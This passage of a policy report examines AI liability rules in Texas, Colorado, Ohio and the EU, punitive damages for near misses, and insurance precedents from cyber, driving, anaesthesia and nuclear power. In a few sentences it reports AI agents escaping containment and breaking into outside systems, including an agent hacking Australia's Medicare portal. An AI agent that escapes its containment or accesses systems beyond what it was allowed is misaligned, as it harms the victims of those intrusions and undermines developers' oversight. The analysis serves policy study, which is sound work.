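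Only Texas's attorney general can enforce the Act, so this defence does not stop a customer from suing for negligence, though following NIST's framework may help a firm show that it took reasonable care. Attorneys general do sue AI developers. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight of them, though not Texas's, filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. But under NIST's framework, firms are meant to measure their risks without having to meet a set failure rate, so a firm could comply with it and still run a dangerous system.

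Colorado's 2024 AI Act required firms to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, and presumed they had taken such care if they followed the Act's requirements. It also gave a defence to firms that found and corrected their own violations while following NIST's framework or an equivalent. Legislators postponed the Act until June 2026, then replaced it that May with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. The new law drops the original duty and presumption, so firms that had invested in compliance to earn the Act's protections never got to use them.

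Ohio has offered wider protection since 2018, though for cybersecurity rather than AI. A business whose security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's, has a defence to tort claims that its poor security caused a data breach. For the online retailer, this defence could matter more than any AI law. If the programme cut the risk of a leak by a tenth, it would prevent $20,000 of expected loss a year but could be worth up to $200,000 to the retailer, ten times as much.

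The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes claims easier to prove. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until that date to write it into national law. Claimants still have to prove defect, damage and causation, but a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

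The Directive makes test records more valuable because a firm needs them to rebut a presumption. In the earlier example, suppose the presumptions raised the victims' chance of winning against an untested firm from 30% to 80%. The firm's expected liability would rise from $600,000 to $1.6 million, and testing, at $1.3 million, would become cheaper than not testing. Disclosure alone would not create this incentive, because a firm that ran no tests would have no results to disclose.

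The Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss. A European family in the Raines' position could claim under it, but a customer misled about a refund could not. The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make fault easier to prove in other cases, but has withdrawn it. Sarel had criticised the package because it tied liability to regulatory duties, which might lead firms to do more than was worthwhile to avoid being sued. The revised Directive keeps some of that link through its presumption about broken safety rules.

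### Putting a price on a near miss

None of these rules deters a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer. Weil's proposal for punitive damages after near misses would charge the developer earlier, when a smaller accident reveals the same danger. For the charge to cover the whole risk, the court would have to set

punitive damages = probability of the catastrophe × its harm ÷ probability of the near miss.

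Suppose a badly contained agent has a 1 in 100 chance each year of breaking into another company's system, which would cost $2 million to clean up, and a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $1 million a year. To make the defendant pay for that expected harm through break-in cases, a court would have to add $100 million to each $2 million award.

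There is no record to check the figure of 1 in 100,000 against. If the true chance were ten times higher or lower, the right award would be $1 billion or $10 million. When Murray and colleagues had simulated experts estimate the losses from ransomware, a crime with a long history, their estimates varied by a factor of about 200. Each side in a near-miss case could easily find a real expert whose estimate suited it.

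American law would also have to change. Punitive damages normally require malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional, while the award in the example is 50 times the compensation. The claimant must also have suffered some harm. The OpenAI agent that hacked Australia's Medicare portal may have caused too little harm to be worth suing over, even though the breach was a clear sign of poor containment.

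Such large awards would give developers another reason not to look for break-ins. If outsiders discover only one in four of the break-ins a developer hides, the developer expects to pay an average of $25 million in punitive damages for each one it hides. A court could encourage developers to report break-ins promptly by charging less than $25 million for each one they report, but that charge would cover less than a quarter of the catastrophic risk. If outsiders discovered more of the hidden break-ins, the court could charge more for reported ones and still encourage reporting.

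The non-profits that sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in November 2026 are asking for an injunction instead of damages. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they cite the escape of OpenAI's agents in July, which the company discovered only days later, and a series of later disclosures. To grant an injunction, the court would not have to put a dollar value on a catastrophe. But the judge would still have to decide whether the danger was great enough to justify blocking further development of the most advanced models, as the non-profits want, using incident reports that come largely from the companies.

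## Evidence from other industries: did measured risk and lower premiums reduce harm?

Generative AI is too new for anyone to know whether cheaper insurance makes it safer, but insurers in other industries have rewarded safety with lower premiums for decades. A fall in harm does not by itself show that the lower premiums worked, because insurers also cut premiums after an industry has become safer for other reasons, and they prefer customers who were already careful.

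### Cyber insurance: questionnaires, scans and discounts

Cyber insurance pays for losses from hacking, stolen data and computer failures. It is the closest comparison to AI insurance because the technology changes quickly, many firms depend on the same suppliers, and an insurer cannot judge a firm's security by inspecting its offices.

Cyber insurers began by sending applicants long questionnaires. A firm might truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication when it does so for email but not for the account that controls its customer database. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that questionnaires often miss such details. Most insurers therefore based premiums on revenue or industry, and a firm that spent more on security often paid no less for its cover. Brokers and customers also resisted closer inspection,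 so an insurer that insisted on it risked losing business.

Over the past decade, insurers have added scans that check an applicant's security from the outside in minutes. A scan can find an out-of-date program on a public server, but it cannot show whether the firm's backups work or whether an employee will reset a password for a caller posing as a colleague. This gap is serious because about 60% of breaches in 2024 involved a human element, according to Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025).

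Suppose a firm pays a cyber premium of $100,000 and could buy better security for $60,000 a year. The largest discount that cyber insurers usually offer, 25%, would save it $25,000, so it would buy the security only if it expected to avoid at least $35,000 a year in uninsured losses. It may well expect to, since Trout and colleagues cite a finding that insurance covers only 28% of an insured firm's losses in the average breach. At that rate, the firm would bear $720,000 of a $1 million breach. Insured firms therefore have a strong reason to improve their security even without a discount, so when they do improve it, it is hard to attribute the improvement to the discount.

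### Whether security controls predict claims

The broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' questionnaire answers with cyber claims in 2023. Firms that had hardened their systems, for instance by switching off unneeded features, were about one-sixth as likely to have an incident as firms that had not. Multi-factor authentication made less difference. Firms that did not require it for all remote and administrative access were about 1.4 times as likely to have an incident as firms that did.

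Questionnaires are therefore somewhat informative, despite their faults. But a firm that hardens its systems probably does many other things well, so a government deciding whether to subsidise hardening needs to know how much of the difference would remain between otherwise similar firms.

Insurers could use their own records to test whether requiring a control reduces claims. When an insurer starts to require a control on 1 January, customers whose policies renew that month must install it almost a year before those whose policies renew in December. Renewal dates have little to do with how careful a firm is, so comparing the two groups' claims over that year would be close to an experiment. If 2% of firms without the control and 1% of firms with it made a claim each year, the insurer would need about 2,300 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

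### Why some cyber insurers do better than others

An insurer's loss ratio is the amount it pays in claims divided by the premiums it collects. Trout and colleagues rank the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups by loss ratio for each year from 2018 to 2024. The gap between the best and worst quarters of these groups was 53 percentage points in 2019 and widened to 74 in 2020, during a surge in ransomware. They argue that the best insurers chose customers more carefully, required better security and helped them prevent losses.

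Luck could produce a gap of this size. Each quartile contains only five groups, and the ranking depends on the results it is supposed to explain. If all 20 groups were equally skilled and chance alone moved their loss ratios with a standard deviation of 25 points, the best five would still average about 61 points below the worst five. A better test would be whether the same insurers perform best year after year. Trout and colleagues offer some evidence of this kind, since specialists that help their customers prevent losses, such as Corvus and Beazley, also report low loss ratios.

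A low loss ratio can also come from high premiums. If two insurers each pay $6 million in claims, but one collects $10 million in premiums and the other $15 million, their loss ratios are 60% and 40%, even though their customers suffered the same losses. An insurer can also lower its ratio by turning careless firms away, but hackers can still attack those firms, so total harm does not fall.

The average loss ratio shows whether insurers charge enough overall. In 2017 the NotPetya attack alone cost insurers $3 billion, yet the American industry paid out only 32.4% of its premiums, according to Trout. Loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff attribute the higher ratios to insurers' failure to anticipate ransomware. Trout blames the pandemic, which hardly anyone had foreseen and which pushed staff into insecure remote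 work. On either account, insurers recovered largely by raising premiums generally. A cyber insurer can make steady profits with a credibility weight close to zero, and Trout accepts that a healthy average ratio is little evidence that insurers price individual firms correctly.

### What happened to insured firms in Germany

According to German industry figures reported by Allianz Commercial, insured firms' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, while the economic impact of cybercrime rose by 250%. The company, which sells cyber insurance, attributes the slower rise among insured firms to the security that insurers require, the advice they give and their help after an attack.

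Michael Daum, the insurer's head of cyber claims, offers a rival explanation in the same report. He says that attackers are "moving down the chain where companies are less well protected", and that the specialists who respond to attacks are mostly busy with smaller and uninsured firms. Ransomware featured in 88% of breaches at small and medium-sized firms and 39% at large ones.

Insured firms can become safer while total harm stays the same if attackers change targets. Suppose criminals attack 100 insured firms and 100 uninsured ones each year. The insured firms improve their security, and half of the attacks on them move to uninsured firms, so insured firms now suffer 50 attacks and uninsured firms 150. An insurer would be right to give the better-protected firms a discount, but a government that subsidised their insurance would not have reduced the total number of attacks.

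The two German figures may also measure different things, because an insurer that raises deductibles or narrows its cover will record smaller losses even if its customers lose as much as before. Careful firms may also have been the only ones able to get insurance.

Allianz's claims data suggest how insured firms might have reduced their losses. In the first half of 2025, the company received about as many claims as a year earlier, but about 30% fewer above €1 million. Allianz Commercial attributes this partly to earlier detection, because an attack that reaches data theft and encryption can cost 1,000 times as much as one the victim stops early. The online retailer could similarly measure how quickly it can shut down a faulty agent, as well as how often the agent fails.

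### How good the case against cyber insurers is

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that cyber insurers have mostly helped customers limit their liability and have done little to improve their security. They point to weak questionnaires and a lack of evidence about which controls work. Even an insurer's claims files may not record which safeguards a victim had, because lawyers worry that a court will see the record.

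Their argument is convincing about discounts, since insurers cannot reward security with a premium based on revenue, but it is less convincing about required controls. Insurers eventually agreed to require multi-factor authentication and software that detects intruders, and Marsh McLennan's figures suggest that multi-factor authentication helps somewhat. Trout and colleagues think that an earlier requirement might have limited the surge in ransomware, and they blame competition between insurers for the delay.

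Cyber insurance can also encourage the crime it covers, because a criminal may prefer to attack a firm whose insurer will pay the ransom. Most insurers do not face this problem. It could arise if somebody hijacks the retailer's agent to steal data, but not if the agent invents a refund policy by itself.

### Monitored driving and crash ratings

Car insurance provides better evidence about individual rewards, because insurers have many customers and frequent claims. In *Buying Data from Consumers* (2021), Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman studied an American car insurer that offered drivers a possible discount on later premiums for using a temporary tracking device. The drivers who accepted were already safer than average, and they became about 30% safer while the insurer was monitoring them.

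The study separates the effect of monitoring from the effect of who volunteers, which a simple comparison of volunteers with other drivers would combine. Suppose that ordinary drivers make 100 claims per 1,000 drivers a year, and that volunteers would make 80 without monitoring (both figures are invented). A 30% improvement reduces the volunteers' claims to 56, which is 44% fewer than other drivers make. Monitoring accounts for only 24 of that 44-claim difference, and the other 20 come from safer drivers being more likely to volunteer.

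This is the clearest evidence in any of these industries that people take more care when their own premium depends on it. But the improvement applies only to the monitored period and to people who chose monitoring. A retailer might likewise have staff read every refund promise during an auditor's visit and approve them unread for the rest of the year. Continuous monitoring would therefore be a better basis for its discount than an annual test.

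American insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crashes new cars under standard conditions and publishes safety ratings. These ratings reward manufacturers rather than drivers. Manufacturers redesign their cars mainly to sell more of them, so the reward does not depend on premiums. Trout and colleagues report that the risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from model years 2010 to 2016 than in those from 1995 to 1999, and attribute much of the improvement to design changes that the ratings prompted.

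The figure counts only people in a rollover, so better roads that prevent rollovers cannot explain it. Wider use of seat belts and stricter federal standards might explain part of it. The ratings and the standards also influenced each other, since regulators could demand more once manufacturers had shown that safer designs were possible.

Researchers have also checked whether the crash tests predict real deaths. In 2011 Eric Teoh and Adrian Lund of the institute found that drivers of cars with a good side-impact rating were 70% less likely to die in a crash on the driver's side than drivers of cars with a poor rating, after adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the car's type and weight. Nobody has yet compared generative AI systems' scores on a safety test with the losses their users later suffered.

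Property insurers use a similar approach for whole towns. The Insurance Services Office scores a community's fire protection from 0 to 105.5 and separately grades how well it enforces building codes. Residents of places with better fire scores pay lower premiums. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that updated building codes save $11 for every dollar they cost. This shows that the codes are worth their cost, but towns might have adopted them even without lower premiums.

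### Anaesthesia

Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to about one in 100,000 by the 1990s. Trout and colleagues give much of the credit to a project in which malpractice insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists pooled records of settled claims, learned how patients had been hurt, and promoted better practices. Insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for anaesthetists who adopted them.

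The project began during a sharp rise in malpractice premiums. *Closed Claims Project Shows Safety Evolution* (Posner, 2001) explains that the project's founders wanted to identify the main sources of loss and find ways to prevent them, and that they expected premiums to fall once fewer patients were injured. According to Trout and colleagues, the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% in the 1970s to 32% by the 1990s. Claims data do not record how many operations went well, so this drop shows that the typical claim became less severe, but not how much safer operations became.

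According to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF), Mutual Insurance in Alabama began giving a 20% credit in July 1990 to anaesthetists who agreed to use two monitors and document their use. The monitors measure oxygen in the patient's blood and carbon dioxide in the patient's breath. This condition was unusually easy to check, and the insurer could give the credit without estimating each doctor's accident rate.

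Colorado's experience suggests that the credit may not have been necessary. The doctors' insurer there had issued safety guidelines four years earlier, but it did not require or pay doctors to follow them. Claims against anaesthetists still fell over the next three years, and the insurer then lowered their premiums. *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) likewise describes premium cuts elsewhere as following a fall in insurers' payouts.

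A lower premium for the whole profession gives each doctor very little reason to take more care. If 200 anaesthetists share the savings equally, a doctor whose new monitor prevents $10,000 of claims gets back $50. Doctors probably adopted the monitors mainly because they did not want to harm patients, or because their colleagues had made monitoring the accepted standard.

Specialists disagreed about the cause at the time. APSF's *Anesthesiologists' Malpractice Premiums Declining* favours standards and monitors as the explanation but lists better training, more capable practitioners and greater interest in risk management as alternatives. These explanations are hard to separate because they had the same origin. *The Evolution of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Movement in America* (2021) describes how a small group of leaders set up the foundation, the committees on standards and safety, and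 the claims project in the mid-1980s. The Colorado case and the order of events suggest pooling the claims did more good than the individual discounts.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear insurers had almost no claims to learn from, so they had to rely on inspection. American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on certain compulsory cover, employs nuclear engineers to inspect the plants it insures. It can add a surcharge to a plant's premium based on their findings, and these surcharges make premiums differ by up to about 40%. Trout reports that the inspectors' ratings correlate with the findings of the government's nuclear regulator and with the industry's private safety index. The inspectors are therefore probably measuring something real, although all three could miss the same risks.

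The insurers also seem to have judged the overall danger well. A 1981 study worked backwards from their premiums and concluded that they expected about one serious accident in every 400 years of running a reactor. The latest government estimate had been one in every 20,000 years. In a country with 100 reactors, the insurers' rate would mean an accident every four years, and the government's would mean one every 200 years. A 1992 study of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. They may have been partly lucky, because a premium usually includes something extra for uncertainty, so the accident rate it implies is higher than the insurer actually expects.

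After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant owners realised how much they could lose on their own uninsured property. They created an institute to accredit operators and inspect one another's plants, and a mutual insurer that supported it with premium discounts. American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another core melt, whereas a rate of one per 400 reactor-years would have meant about ten.

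Such a large difference is very unlikely to be luck, so the plants almost certainly became safer. But the discounts were only one possible cause. The government tightened its rules after the accident, and owners knew that another accident might end public support for nuclear power. A 40% difference in premium is also small compared with the cost of losing a reactor. The insurers have limited the amount they could lose, and their maximum cover has hardly grown since 1957, after adjusting for inflation.

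### What the successes had in common

Car insurance, anaesthesia and nuclear power improved under conditions that cyber insurance met only in part.

| Condition | Where it held | Generative AI today |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards change slowly | Driving, crash safety, anaesthesia, nuclear power | Rarely for models; more often for limits on what an agent can do |
| Losses are frequent enough to count | Driving, crash safety, anaesthesia | For common mistakes, if firms keep logs; not for catastrophes |
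| Firms or insurers pool their data | Crash safety, anaesthesia, nuclear power | Barely |
| Insurers pay when they misjudge a risk | Driving, anaesthesia, nuclear power | At a few specialist insurers |

An industry does not need to meet every condition. Nuclear insurers had few losses to count, but they had skilled inspectors, a monopoly and a regulator working alongside them. The successes also tended to involve a precaution that somebody could check, such as a monitor in an operating theatre or a stronger car roof.

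Slow technological change helps insurers because a precaution must stay useful long enough for them to find out that it works. Trout and colleagues estimate that the cycle of developing a technology, deploying it and learning from its use takes about ten years for cars and eight months for AI agents. Deaths from anaesthesia took about two decades to fall tenfold, and AI agents would go through about 30 cycles in that time. The shorter cycle lets insurers learn faster, but much of what they learn about one model will not apply to the next. Precautions that do not depend on the model, such as requiring a person to approve every refund promise, should give more lasting results.

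False refund promises, like traffic accidents, are common and fairly similar to one another, but they are harder to notice because an agent usually keeps working normally after a mistake. Model providers could supply an equivalent of the driver's tracking device. Trout and colleagues suggest that providers could tell insurers which model an agent uses, whether its filters are on, how often it moves money or changes outside systems, and whether it stops for human approval when it should. The retailer and its customers would lose some privacy, and the retailer would still need someone to check a sample of the answers.

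A leak of the customer database is more like the risks that cyber insurance covers, because criminals change their methods when defences improve. Leaks are also rare, so insurers would have to pool their records. Major cyber insurers did not form a data-sharing partnership until 2021. Schwarcz and Wolff think governments could have required firms to report cyber incidents twenty years earlier if governments had not expected the private sector to collect the data. Schwarcz and Wolff recommend mandatory reporting for AI.

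Insurers may be more willing to share AI data than they were to share cyber data. Trout and colleagues point out that a hallucination rate does not help an attacker or identify a customer. An insurer also gives up less by sharing information that will be out of date within months. But shared records will contain little about AI if most insurers exclude it from their policies, and an insurer that excludes AI loses no money if it misjudges how dangerous an agent is.

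Trout cites workplace injuries as evidence for strict liability. In the 1910s, American states made employers responsible for workplace injuries, and insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, although new machinery probably also contributed. The law on harm from generative AI is much less settled, so AI insurers still have good reason to spend money on lawyers instead of engineers.

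In terms of catastrophic risk, the leading AI developers resemble nuclear plant owners in some ways. There are few of them, each could cause enormous damage, and one company's accident could harm the whole industry. But nuclear engineers could inspect the pumps and valves whose failure would cause an accident, while METR's reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a dangerous model. AI developers also lack a shared insurer with billions of dollars at stake and the right to inspect them.
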